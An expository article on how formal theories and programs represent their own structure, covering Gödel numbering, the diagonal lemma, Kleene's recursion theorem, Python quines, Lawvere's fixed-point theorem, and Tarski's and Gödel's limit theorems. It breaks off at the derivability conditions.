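# How formal and computational systems can represent their own structure

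## What self-representation means and what it requires

Self-representation means that a system contains a description of its own expressions, rules or behaviour. The systems discussed here are formal theories, which derive sentences from axioms, and computer programs. A theory about whole numbers can encode claims about which of its own sentences have proofs. A program can hold a copy of its own source code and run calculations on it. Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing used both possibilities in the 1930s to find limits on proof and computation. Later work extended self-representation to the design of programming languages and the theory of agents that reason about themselves.

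Self-reference is a wider notion than self-representation. In *Self-reference and Logic*, Bolander (2005) applies the term to anything that refers to itself, and his candidates include thoughts, pictures and novels as well as sentences and programs. The best-known case is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", which is true if it is not true, and not true if it is. Self-reference alone does not cause the contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives the example "This sentence contains four words", which refers to itself just as directly but is merely false, since it has five. Much of the technical work is finding out which claims about itself a system can contain without contradiction.

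### Formal theories

A formal theory has a precisely defined language, a set of axioms in that language, and rules of inference that produce new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. A theorem is a sentence that has a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* adds that a mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule, a requirement on which the later results depend.

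Checking a proof is then mechanical. Finding out whether a sentence has a proof is much harder. In *Gödel's Proof*, Suber warns against confusing the two tasks, because theories of the usual strength have a mechanical test for being a proof but usually lack one for being a theorem. A machine can list all the proofs one after another, and every theorem will eventually appear. If a sentence is not a theorem, the search goes on forever without showing that no proof exists.

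A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is complete if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. Consistency and completeness depend only on what the theory proves, whereas soundness also depends on what its sentences mean. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true of the objects its users intend it to describe. A sound theory is consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. For example, a theory of whole numbers whose only axiom is "there is exactly one number" is consistent, because the axiom would be true in a world with exactly one object. It is unsound because there is more than one whole number. In classical logic, an inconsistent theory proves every sentence of its language, because a contradiction implies every sentence.

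Robinson arithmetic, written Q, is a very weak theory of the whole numbers. Its language has symbols for zero, addition, multiplication and the successor of a number, that is, the next number, written S. Three of its seven axioms concern succession: zero is not a successor, numbers with the same successor are equal, and every number is either zero or a successor. The other four are equations that fix addition and multiplication:

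- x + 0 = x
- x + Sy = S(x + y)
- x · 0 = 0
- x · Sy = (x · y) + x

Every number has a name in this language, called its numeral. The numeral for 3 is SSS0. Q can prove the value of any particular sum by applying the equations repeatedly. For 1 + 1, the second equation turns S0 + S0 into S(S0 + 0), and the first turns that into SS0, which is 2. Q also proves every instance of x + y = y + x with particular numbers, such as 5 + 7 = 7 + 5, but it does not prove the general law.

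Peano arithmetic, or PA, adds induction to Q. For each formula φ(x), it has an axiom saying that if φ holds of 0, and holds of a number's successor whenever it holds of the number, then φ holds of all numbers. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a routine check can still determine whether a given sentence is one of them. Logicians generally treat PA as the standard theory of arithmetic. Q matters because, although it is weak, it can prove the result of any particular computation that finishes, so the results on self-representation apply even to it.

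### Using an expression and naming it

"Monday follows Sunday" uses the word "Monday" to talk about a day. "'Monday' has six letters" mentions the word, and the quotation marks turn it into a name for itself. Confusing use with mention produces nonsense, since days have no letters.

A system that represents itself needs names for its own expressions, as English has quotations for English words. Literal quotation is not quite enough, because a sentence cannot contain its own quotation. The quotation, with its marks, would be longer than the sentence.

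In arithmetic, a Gödel numbering assigns a number to every sentence, and the numeral for that number can serve as the sentence's name. A formula about numbers can then also be read as a formula about sentences. Logicians write ⌜φ⌝ for the numeral that names the sentence φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Liar Paradox* cautions that these corner quotes are not ordinary quotation marks. The term inside the theory denotes a number, and only the coding connects that number with a sentence. It remains disputed whether this connection is close enough for the formula to be *about* the sentence.

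### Machines and oracles

Turing defined his machines in 1936 to make the idea of a mechanical procedure exact. A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares with one symbol on each, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Its behaviour depends only on the current state and the scanned symbol. For each such pair, a table of rules fixes which symbol the machine prints, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example that needs only two rules, with a blank square counting as 0:

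- In state q₁, scanning 0: print 0, move right, go to state q₂.
- In state q₂, scanning 0: print 1, move right, go to state q₁.

This machine writes 0101… forever when started in q₁ on a blank tape. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, that anything a mechanical procedure can compute can be computed by some Turing machine.

One of these machines, Turing's universal machine U, can do the work of all the others. Turing wrote a machine's rules as a string of letters, which a simple substitution turns into a number; the first rule above becomes 731335311. U starts with such a string on its tape. One region of the tape holds the rules of the machine U imitates, and the other holds a running record of that machine's tape, head position and state. At each step U reads the latest state and symbol from the record, finds the matching rule, and adds the resulting situation to the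 record. The rules and the record are strings of the same kind, and U copies, compares and marks them by the same operations. A user can also give U a description of U itself.

For some questions, no Turing machine gives the right answer in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given machine will ever stop on a given input. An oracle is an imaginary device that supplies the answers to such a question. Turing introduced the idea soon after his machines, and Wolfram Science's *Oracles [for universal systems]* records his observation that a halting oracle for one universal machine is enough to answer the question for every machine. Since the universal machine can imitate any other, a question about another machine can be translated into a question about the universal one.

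### Cantor's diagonal argument

Georg Cantor published in 1891 the argument that lies behind nearly every limit on self-representation. It starts from a table of 0s and 1s.

| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |

The diagonal is 0, 1, 0, 1, and swapping every digit gives 1, 0, 1, 0. This sequence is not one of the four rows, because it differs from row 1 in the first place, from row 2 in the second, from row 3 in the third and from row 4 in the fourth. Four rows obviously can't include all sixteen sequences of four digits, but the same construction works for an infinite list of infinite sequences. The swapped diagonal of any such list is a 0/1 sequence that the list omits, so no list contains every infinite 0/1 sequence.

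Now let the rows stand for programs, and the columns for descriptions of those programs in the same order. Suppose each of these programs answers 0 or 1 to every input. The entry in row m, column n is program m's answer when given the description of program n. The diagonal then records each program's answer to its own description.

Suppose further that a program can generate this list. Then we can write a program D that computes the swapped diagonal. Given the description of program n, D runs program n on that description and returns the opposite answer. D always answers, so a list of all the programs that always answer would have to include it. But then D, given its own description, would have to return the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. So D is not on the list, and no program can list all the programs that always answer without including some that do not.

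Russell's paradox uses the same diagonal construction. The rows and columns both stand for sets, and an entry is 1 where the column's set is a member of the row's set. The swapped diagonal is the set R of all sets that are not members of themselves, so R would be a member of itself exactly if it were not. This is a contradiction in naive set theory, which implies that R exists. Cantor's argument does not assume that the swapped diagonal is already in the table, so it shows only that the table omits it.

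The limit remains even if programs can consult an oracle that decides whether ordinary machines halt. The same argument then shows that no program with this oracle can decide, in general, whether machines that use the oracle halt.

The argument requires the swap to change every entry. If a program may run forever on some inputs, its row has gaps, and D can have a gap where its own row meets the diagonal, so there is no contradiction. If the entries are probabilities and the swap turns p into 1 − p, an entry of one half stays the same.

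### Four questions

A system's self-representation can be judged by whether the system can name its own parts, compute or prove facts about them, and rely on what it proves, and by whether its description of itself affects what it does. A system can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

A theory needs little to name its own sentences. Presburger arithmetic, a theory of the whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, has a numeral for every number, so it has a name for each of its sentences once they are coded as numbers. But it can do little with these names. Presburger showed in 1929 that the theory is complete and that an algorithm decides every one of its sentences. A consistent theory that could represent all the computable operations on its codes would be undecidable, so Presburger arithmetic cannot represent them all.

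Q, which has axioms for multiplication, can represent them all. Even so, it can prove only some facts about itself, and the division follows the line that Suber draws. For any particular sequence of formulas, Q correctly proves either that the sequence is a proof in Q or that it is not. Q also proves that a sentence has a proof whenever one exists, but it cannot in general prove that a sentence has none. Similarly, the universal machine can run a copy of itself from a description for a million steps and show the copy's state at the end, but it has no general way to find out whether the copy would ever stop.

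A theory would trust its own proofs, in the sense meant here, if it proved "if φ has a proof in this theory, then φ" for every sentence φ. Checking individual proofs correctly is not enough. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves even its own consistency, which is a much weaker claim than soundness. People who accept the axioms of PA will naturally think PA is sound, but PA does not prove it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises the problem for an agent that builds a more intelligent successor. Such an agent has to rely on reasoning more powerful than its own, and Löb's theorem obstructs the obvious way of justifying that reliance.

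A system can represent itself without the representation affecting how it behaves. Proving a theorem in PA about proofs in PA does not change which sentences PA can prove. Similarly, if we write a description of the universal machine U on U's own tape and change one of the described rules, the simulated copy will behave differently, but the outer machine will keep following its original rules, which are not on the tape. Some designers of programming languages therefore require a causal connection, under which a change to the description changes the running program.

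Self-representation is a practical problem for the agents Demski and Garrabrant describe, which are part of the world they act on. A video-game player, by contrast, stands outside the game and never has to think about himself. An agent inside its world is made of the same sort of parts as its surroundings, so it can modify itself. It is also smaller than that world, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of the whole. One example they give is a short program that searches for proofs about what would follow from each of its possible outputs, then chooses an output based on what it finds. Because these proofs affect what the program does, proving a statement about itself can make that statement true.

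The main views differ on how much self-representation requires. Some hold that encoding is enough, so a system represents itself once codes stand for its expressions and it can prove or compute the right facts about those codes. Others are more cautious and avoid full self-reference, either by stacking theories so that each describes only those below it or by weakening a theory until it can describe itself without contradiction. Those who require a causal link count a description as a self-description only if it and the running system change together. A fourth group keeps full self-reference but accepts that the system will give no answer, or a random one, where the diagonal argument would otherwise produce a contradiction.

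## How a theory or a program can contain its own description

Those who hold that encoding is enough can point out that self-description requires only ordinary operations on numbers or strings. Arithmetic has no axioms about sentences, and a programming language needs no special instruction for reading a program's own text. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) lists three main ideas in the standard proofs of the incompleteness theorems: coding expressions as numbers, representing computations inside the theory, and self-reference. On the encoding view, self-reference follows from the other two. A theory that has both already contains sentences equivalent to claims about their own Gödel numbers, and removing these sentences would mean giving up some arithmetic. The incompleteness theorems also need no richer kind of self-description than this.

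### Numbering formulas

A small alphabet is enough to show how Gödel numbering works.

| Symbol | 0 | S | + | = | x | ¬ | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

To find the Gödel number of a string, we replace each symbol with its digit. The formula x = S0 becomes 5421, and the table lets us decode 5421 back into x = S0. Some numbers stand for nonsense, such as 4433, which decodes to "= = + +". No symbol uses the digit 0, so it can separate the formulas in a list. The list "0 = 0, x = S0" gets the number 14105421, and a whole proof gets a single number in the same way. The same method works for a full language of arithmetic, which has more than nine symbols and so needs longer blocks of digits.

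Operations on strings now correspond to operations on numbers. Suppose we replace x in x = S0 with SS0, the numeral for 2. The Gödel number of SS0 is 221, and that of the rest of the formula, = S0, is 421, so the result has the number 221 · 1000 + 421 = 221421. This decodes to SS0 = S0, which is false but is the correct result of the substitution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that substitution is purely mechanical, and that the matching operation on Gödel numbers is too.

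We can also substitute a formula's own number into it. Replacing x in x = S0 with the numeral for 5421 gives a sentence that begins with 5,421 copies of S and means that 5421 equals 1, which is false. Its Gödel number is 5,421 twos followed by 1421.

The diagonal function d generalizes this operation. If n is the Gödel number of a formula whose only free variable is x, then d(n) is the Gödel number of the sentence formed by replacing x with the numeral for n. (A variable is free if no "for all" or "there is" governs it.) For every other n, d(n) is 0. So d(5421) is the 5,425-digit number just described.

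### Representing a computation in a theory

We can compute d, but a theory can use d only if it can prove what its values are. A formula F(x, y) represents a function f in a theory T if, for every number n with f(n) = m, T proves

∀y (F(n̄, y) ↔ y = m̄),

where n̄ and m̄ are the numerals for n and m. This means that T proves both that m is a value of f at n and that nothing else is. The definition asks for a separate proof for each n, and never for one proof that covers all n at once. Q can therefore represent a function even when it proves no general laws about it.

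The Open Logic Project, an open textbook of logic, proves that a function is representable in Q if and only if it is computable. The easy direction is that a representable function is computable. If the formula F represents the function, we can compute its value at n by going through all the proofs in Q until one ends in F(n̄, m̄) for some m, and then outputting m. This answer is right because Q would otherwise prove both that two numbers are equal and that they are not, which the consistency of Q rules out.

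For the other direction, a finished computation leaves a finite record of its steps, so the formula can be "there is a record that starts from x, follows the rules at every step and ends with y". But the language of Q can only describe single numbers, using addition and multiplication, and has no notation for lists.

Gödel solved this with his beta function, which recovers a list from two numbers by division. ProofWiki's *Gödel's Beta Function is Arithmetically Definable* defines β(x, y, z) as the remainder when x is divided by 1 + (z + 1) · y. If x = 67 and y = 2, the divisors for z = 0, 1 and 2 are 3, 5 and 7, and the remainders are 1, 2 and 4, so the pair (67, 2) encodes the list 1, 2, 4. By the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about numbers with given remainders, every finite list of natural numbers has such a pair.

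This device lets a formula define powers of two in a language with no symbol for powers. The formula states that some pair encodes a list that begins with 1, doubles at every step and has m at position n, counting from 0. For 2² = 4, the pair (67, 2) works, and Q can verify each remainder by adding and multiplying particular numbers. Trinity College Dublin's *Representability of primitive recursive functions* points out that the theory does not have to prove the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem only has to be true, so that the pair exists.

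Q must also prove that the function has no second value, so the formula specifies the smallest number that encodes a suitable record. Let w be that number. Q proves that every number is smaller than w, equal to w or larger than w. Only finitely many numbers are smaller, and Q can prove that each of them fails to encode a suitable record. A larger number would not be the smallest, since w already encodes one. Q therefore proves that only w meets the condition, and w determines the function's value.

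### The diagonal lemma

The philosopher W. V. Quine found a way for an English sentence to describe itself without the word "this". Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* discusses Quine's version, which leads to the liar paradox. Here is a harmless variant: "is in English when preceded by its own quotation" is in English when preceded by its own quotation. The sentence quotes only its second half. The unquoted half describes how to build a longer expression from the quoted words, and that expression is the sentence itself.

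The diagonal lemma replaces quotation with substitution. Let T be a theory that represents d, and let A(y) be any formula with y as its only free variable. The lemma states that there is a sentence G such that T proves G ↔ A(⌜G⌝). Rudolf Carnap published the first fairly general version in 1934. The proof has seven lines:

1. Let D(x, y) be a formula that represents d in T.
2. Let B(x) be the formula ∃y (D(x, y) ∧ A(y)). It expresses that the number d(x) has the property A.
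3. Let e be the Gödel number of B(x), and let G be the sentence B(ē), which is ∃y (D(ē, y) ∧ A(y)).
4. Then d(e) is the Gödel number of G, because G is what we get by putting the numeral for e into the formula whose number is e.
5. T proves ∀y (D(ē, y) ↔ y = ⌜G⌝). *Here T must represent substitution.*
6. T therefore proves G ↔ ∃y (y = ⌜G⌝ ∧ A(y)), by replacing D(ē, y) in G with its equivalent.
7. T therefore proves G ↔ A(⌜G⌝).

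Lines 1 to 4 define expressions and state a fact about their numbers that we can check from outside the theory. Lines 6 and 7 are elementary logic. Only line 5 needs arithmetic from T, namely the value of d at the single number e. This is why the proof in *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (2020) can work in Q. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) gives a similar proof in PA. PA also proves that d has exactly one value at every number, but the lemma does not require this.

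For an easy case, let A(y) be "y is even", written ∃z (y = z + z). Then G is equivalent to the claim that its own Gödel number is even. G ends with a closing bracket, so if we keep 8 as the code for that bracket, G's number is even. Q proves that the number is even, so it also proves G. If A(y) is "y is odd" instead, Q disproves the corresponding sentence. Fixed points like these are ordinary, and the interesting cases arise when A is about truth or provability.

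Higuchi (2025) notes in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* that the lemma makes the strings G and A(⌜G⌝) provably equivalent but not identical. Philosophers disagree about whether this equivalence makes G a sentence about itself.

### Programs that use their own text

Kleene's second recursion theorem, published in 1938, is the corresponding result for programs. Its statement and complete proof fill only the last two lines of one part of a short note, as Moschovakis remarks in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*.

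Let every program have a number, and write φₚ for the function that program p computes. The function may lack a value at some inputs, because p may run forever on them. Kavvos (2017), in *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion*, lists three conditions that a reasonable programming language meets:

- Every computable function has a program.
- There is a universal program, which can run any program on any input.
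- There is a computable function S that fixes an input: S(p, n) is a program that does on input y what p does on the two inputs n and y.

Fixing an input is substitution for programs. In many languages it amounts to adding a line such as "x = 3" at the top.

The theorem states that for any computable function f(x, y) there is a program e such that φₑ(y) = f(e, y) for every y, where both sides may be undefined. We can think of f as a plan for using the text of a program, x, together with an ordinary input, y. The program e carries out the plan with its own text in the place of x. The proof follows the diagonal lemma:

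1. Let p be a program that, on inputs x and y, first computes S(x, x) and then computes f(S(x, x), y).
2. Let e be S(p, p).
3. On input y, e does what p does on the inputs p and y, by the definition of S.
4. So e computes f(S(p, p), y), which is f(e, y).

| Diagonal lemma | Second recursion theorem |
|---|---|
| Property A(y) | Plan f(x, y) |
| Diagonal function d(x) | S(x, x) |
| Formula B(x), which applies A to d(x) | Program p, which applies f to S(x, x) |
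| Sentence G, which is B(ē) | Program e, which is S(p, p) |
| T proves G ↔ A(⌜G⌝) | φₑ(y) = f(e, y) |

The function f may specify behavior that no halting program could have. For example, let f(x, y) be 1 more than the output of program x on input y. The theorem supplies a program e whose output, if it had one, would be 1 more than itself. No number is 1 more than itself, so e runs forever on every input, and there is no contradiction.

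Hartley Rogers gave the theorem another well-known form. If h is any computable way of changing programs into programs, then some program e computes the same function as h(e). This follows from Kleene's version by letting f(x, y) be the output of h(x) on input y. For example, Higuchi takes h(n) = n + 1 and concludes that two programs with consecutive numbers compute the same function. The numbers e and h(e) still differ, just as G and A(⌜G⌝) do.

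As Kavvos reports, Rogers showed in 1958 that any two numberings of programs that meet the three conditions are isomorphic, meaning that a computable one-to-one translation matches the programs of one with programs of the other that compute the same functions. For programs, this answers the objection to the encoding view that a self-description is arbitrary because it depends on an arbitrary numbering. The conditions do matter, however. David Riccardi showed in 1980 that in some numberings of the computable functions, Rogers's form of the theorem holds and Kleene's fails.

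The proof of Kleene's form does not use a universal program, so the theorem also holds in some languages too weak to have one, including languages in which every program stops. A program in such a language can contain its own text and measure or copy it, but may be unable to run it.

Kleene also proved a first recursion theorem, which produces recursive functions without giving any program its own text. The factorial function, for example, is defined as 1 at 0 and as y times its value at y − 1 at any other y. Under the first theorem, we start with a function that has no values and apply this definition repeatedly. The first application gives the value at 0, the second adds the value at 1, and so on. The limit of these partial functions is the factorial function. It is the least fixed point of the definition, meaning that it has only the values that follow from the definition.

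To apply the second theorem, we write the definition of the factorial as a plan f(x, y) that runs program x on y − 1 whenever it needs an earlier value. The theorem then supplies a program e that computes factorials by running its own text. This plan would also work with any other program that computes factorials, since it depends only on the outputs of x. But other plans can depend on the text of x, for instance by counting its characters. The second theorem is about self-representation because it allows this broader kind of recursion, which Kavvos calls "intensional".

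### A program that prints itself

A program that prints its own text is the simplest application. We let f(x, y) be x, so that e outputs e on every input. Programmers call such programs quines, after Quine. Here is one in Python:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line, the data part, stores a template of the whole program in s, with the marker %r where a quoted copy of the template belongs. The second line, the code part, replaces %r with a quoted copy of s and prints the result. In the template, \n stands for a line break and %% for a single percent sign.

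When the program runs, Python copies "s = " from the template, then replaces %r with the string in quotation marks, which completes the first line. It then starts a new line and copies the print instruction, with one percent sign instead of two. The output matches the program exactly, except possibly for a final line break, and the program never opens its own source file.

The program can do other things with its text than print it. The following version counts the characters:

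```python
s = 's = %r\nt = s %% s\nprint(len(t))'
t = s % s
print(len(t))
```

The program builds its complete text in t and prints 63, its correct length. We could replace len with any other calculation on t, as long as we make the same change in the template. This is the recursion theorem in practice. The template and the line that fills it supply e, and the rest of the program is the plan f.

### The worry about size

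It seems that a complete description must be at least as large as the thing it describes. A system that contained its own description would then have to contain something as large as itself, along with whatever else it contains. Yanofsky raises a related puzzle about self-reproducing machines. To build one, we would apparently need its description, so we would have to know the machine before building it.

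*Concerning the Representability of Self-Reference in Arithmetic* (2011), a preprint, argues that under conventional codings the substitution function cannot take as its argument the Gödel number of the term that represents it and still yield a finite string. If this is right, a formula with this kind of self-reference could not occur in any finite proof.

In the toy numbering, no sentence can contain the numeral for its own Gödel number. A sentence with k symbols has a number with k digits, and the numeral for that number has one S for each unit, so it is far longer than the sentence. The diagonal lemma does not need such a sentence, because G can describe its own number as d(e) without containing the numeral for it. G contains only the numeral for e, which is the number of B(x). The formula B(x) is a complete, finite string with a variable where a numeral will go, so its number is fixed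 before any substitution. G is longer than B(x) but still finite.

The self-printing program has the same structure. It is 40 characters long, but the string in s has only 20. The string completely describes the program once we know that a quoted copy of the string goes in the gap. The code makes that copy, so the string does not have to include it. This also answers Yanofsky's puzzle, because we can write the string before the program exists.

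The system contains a description of its text or rules, though, not of everything it will do. A two-line program can run forever, and no finite record can list all its steps. So the recursion theorem does not give an agent a detailed model of its whole world, which Demski and Garrabrant say the agent has no room for.

### The common pattern

F. William Lawvere showed in 1969 that Cantor's argument and several of the limits on formal systems are instances of one theorem. Take a table whose rows and columns stand for the same things, and write E(a, b) for the entry in row a and column b. Let g be any operation that changes one entry into another. We go down the diagonal and apply g to each entry, which gives a new row. Suppose this new row is already in the table, as row a. Then its entry in column a is E(a, a), because it is row a, and it is also g(E(a, a)), because of the way we made it.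 So

E(a, a) = g(E(a, a)),

which means that g leaves this entry unchanged. Lawvere's theorem states that if every possible row is in the table, every operation on the entries has a fixed point.

In Cantor's argument, the entries are 0 and 1, and g swaps them. Since g has no fixed point, the new row cannot be in the table. The diagonal lemma uses the same calculation but shows that the new row is in the table, which gives a fixed point.

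For the lemma, the rows and columns stand for formulas with one free variable. The entry in row F and column H is the sentence F(⌜H⌝), which applies F to the Gödel number of H. The operation g turns a sentence P into the sentence A(⌜P⌝). The diagonal entry in column H is H(⌜H⌝), whose Gödel number is d(⌜H⌝). Applying g to this entry gives the new row's entry in column H, the claim that d(⌜H⌝) has the property A. For every H, this claim is B(⌜H⌝), so B is the required row. The entry in row B and column B is the sentence G, which is equivalent to A(⌜G⌝).

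Equivalence replaces equality here, and Yanofsky treats provably equivalent sentences as a single entry. But Higuchi points out that A may hold of one sentence's number and fail for the number of an equivalent sentence. In the toy numbering, for example, "y = 141" holds of the number of 0 = 0 but not of the number of ¬(0 = S0), although Q proves both sentences. The operation g would then give different results for what should be one entry. The seven-line proof avoids this problem because it works with individual strings and their numbers.

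Lawvere stated his theorem in category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them, but the theorem holds under weaker assumptions than his. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) shows that the argument needs little more than the ability to form pairs, and *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* (Roberts, 2021) weakens the assumptions further. With any of these versions, we still have to prove that the required row exists in a given case. Higuchi shows that if every function from columns to entries counts as a row, a table can contain all the rows only when there is just one possible entry. To get a useful fixed point, we therefore have to restrict the rows, for example to those that formulas or programs define, and then prove that the required row is among them. For theories this follows from representability, and for programs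 it follows from the function S.

### Conditions that suffice

A theory has a fixed point for every formula A(y) if it meets these conditions:

- Its formulas have a computable numbering, and its language has a numeral for every number.
- Some formula represents the diagonal function d in the theory.
- The theory has the usual logical rules for "and", "there is" and equality.

Every theory that contains Q meets them. Induction is not necessary, and neither is a provability predicate.

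For a programming language, it is enough that programs can take program texts as input, some program computes S, and one program's output can be another's input.

Presburger arithmetic, which lacks multiplication, meets the first and third conditions for theories but fails the second. The beta function is not available there, since it divides by a product. More directly, the diagonal function d grows too fast to be represented. A function defined by a formula that uses only addition stays below some fixed multiple of its input, plus a constant. But if n is the number of a formula in which x is free, d(n) has more than n digits, as the example of 5421 showed. No formula of Presburger arithmetic represents d, so line 5 of the proof fails.

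Particular fixed points can still exist in Presburger arithmetic. The sentence ¬(0 = S0) has the Gödel number 6714218, which is even. Presburger arithmetic proves both the sentence and the claim that 6714218 is even, so it proves them equivalent. The sentence is therefore a fixed point of "y is even", but only because it is true and happens to end in a symbol with an even code.

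## What a theory cannot define or prove about itself

The diagonal lemma gives every formula a fixed point, and the fixed points of three formulas lead to the main limits on self-representation. "y is not true" leads to Tarski's theorem that a consistent theory cannot define truth for its own language. "y has no proof" leads to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. "If y has a proof, then φ" leads to Löb's theorem, of which the second incompleteness theorem is a special case.

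### Truth

Let T be a theory that contains Q. A truth predicate for T would be a formula Tr(x) in T's own language such that, for every sentence φ of that language, T proves

Tr(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ.

For the sentence 0 = 0, this means that T proves "the Gödel number of 0 = 0 has the property Tr if and only if 0 = 0". The logician Alfred Tarski made such biconditionals the test of a definition of truth. His theorem, published in 1933, is that no consistent T has a truth predicate:

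1. Suppose that Tr(x) is a truth predicate for T.
2. By the diagonal lemma for ¬Tr(x), there is a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ ¬Tr(⌜L⌝). This is the liar sentence.
3. By the supposition, T proves Tr(⌜L⌝) ↔ L.
4. T therefore proves L ↔ ¬L, so T is inconsistent.

The liar sentence is a paradox in English because English already has the word "true", but in arithmetic it is a step in a proof. Line 2 holds for any formula we put in place of Tr, and the contradiction shows that the formula does not express truth. *A Reunion of Godel, Tarski, Carnap, and Rosser* (2022) states the result for Q: adding all the biconditionals for any one formula to Q produces an inconsistent theory.

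In *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma* (2020), Salehi proves another version of the theorem that does not mention axioms: no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the Gödel numbers of the true sentences. The argument is the same, with "it is true that" in place of "T proves that". Stronger axioms don't help because the limit is on what the language can define. A richer language can define truth for arithmetic, but not for itself.

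The proof that arithmetic cannot define its own truth does not need the liar sentence, so banning that sentence would not avoid the result. Salehi also presents a proof that uses Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that no phrase of under twenty words defines", a phrase that has only eleven words. If arithmetic could define truth, it could also define the relation "formula α defines the number y", which holds when a certain sentence about α and y is true. There would then be a formula, of some length ℓ, for "x is the least number that no formula shorter than v defines". Setting v to 6ℓ gives a formula of length 5ℓ + 24 in Salehi's notation, which is less than 6ℓ. Only finitely many formulas are shorter than 6ℓ, so there is a least number that none of them defines. The new formula defines that number despite being one of them, which is a contradiction. Salehi grants that it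 is debatable whether this proof is really free of circularity.

Salehi also shows that undefinability and self-reference are equivalent, at least as far as truth is concerned. Take any formula A(x). By Tarski's theorem, ¬A(x) does not define truth, so there is some sentence θ for which ¬A(⌜θ⌝) and θ have opposite truth values. Then A(⌜θ⌝) and θ have the same truth value, so θ is a fixed point of A. This proves a form of the diagonal lemma.

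### Gödel's first incompleteness theorem

Arithmetic can define provability, however. If a program can recognize the axioms of T, Q represents the relation "x is the Gödel number of a proof in T of the sentence with Gödel number y" by some formula Prf(x, y). The provability predicate Prov(y) is ∃x Prf(x, y). We write □φ for Prov(⌜φ⌝), the arithmetical sentence meant to express that φ has a proof in T.

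Arithmetic can define the set of theorems of T but not the set of truths, so the two sets differ. If T is sound, then some truths are not theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gödel first came to incompleteness this way in 1930, while trying to prove the consistency of a stronger theory by arithmetical means. The argument does not give an example of a truth that T cannot prove, and it relies on a notion of truth that many philosophers in Vienna distrusted at the time. So Gödel worked out a proof that needs only syntactic assumptions.

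Apply the diagonal lemma to ¬Prov(y). This gives a sentence G, the Gödel sentence of T, such that T proves

G ↔ ¬□G.

*If T is consistent, T does not prove G.* Suppose T proves G. Then some number n codes the proof, so T proves Prf(n̄, ⌜G⌝) by calculation, and hence □G. But T also proves ¬□G, from G and the equivalence above, so T is inconsistent.

*If T is 1-consistent, T does not prove ¬G.* Suppose T did prove ¬G. By the equivalence, T would also prove □G, which states that some number codes a proof of G. Since T is consistent, no number does, and T proves this for each number in turn: ¬Prf(0, ⌜G⌝), ¬Prf(S0, ⌜G⌝) and so on. T would then prove both that some number codes a proof of G and, for each particular number, that it does not. This would not make T inconsistent, because no single proof in T covers all the numbers, so we need the separate assumption of 1-consistency to rule it out.

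Gödel assumed ω-consistency, which forbids this combination for every formula. The proof needs it only for Σ₁ sentences, which have the form "there is a number x such that …", followed by a condition that we can check for any given x by a finite search. This restricted assumption is called 1-consistency. It is equivalent to Σ₁-soundness, which means that T proves no false Σ₁ sentence.

If T is consistent, no number codes a proof of G. G is equivalent to that claim, so G is true. We can add G to T as a new axiom, but the enlarged theory still has mechanically recognizable axioms, so it has a Gödel sentence of its own.

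J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936 by changing the provability predicate. Let Prov*(y) mean that some number codes a proof of the sentence y, and no smaller number codes a proof of its negation. If T is consistent, Prov* holds of exactly the same sentences as Prov. Let R be a sentence such that T proves R ↔ ¬Prov*(⌜R⌝). If a consistent T proved R, no number below the code of that proof would code a proof of ¬R. T can prove this by checking finitely many cases, so it would prove Prov*(⌜R⌝) and hence ¬R, contradicting its consistency. If T instead proved ¬R by a proof with code m, no number up to m would code a proof of R, and T could prove this too. T would then prove that any proof of R has a code larger than m, which codes a proof of ¬R. It would therefore prove ¬Prov*(⌜R⌝) and hence R, again contradicting its consistency. Consistency alone therefore ensures that T neither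 proves nor disproves R.

The same kind of argument shows that a consistent T cannot represent the set of its own theorems. Suppose that for some formula B(y), T proved B(⌜φ⌝) whenever φ is a theorem and ¬B(⌜φ⌝) whenever φ is not. Take a sentence K such that T proves K ↔ ¬B(⌜K⌝). If K is a theorem, T proves both B(⌜K⌝) and ¬B(⌜K⌝), so T is inconsistent. If K is not a theorem, T proves ¬B(⌜K⌝) and therefore K, which is a contradiction. Since Q represents every relation that a program can decide, no program can decide which sentences are theorems of a consistent T.

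### Three conditions on a provability predicate

For the first theorem, it is enough that T can recognize individual proofs. The second theorem and Löb's theorem depend on what T can prove about provability in general. The usual requirements are the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb conditions, which apply to all sentences φ and ψ:

- **D1.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- **D2.** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
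- **D3.** T proves □φ → □□φ.

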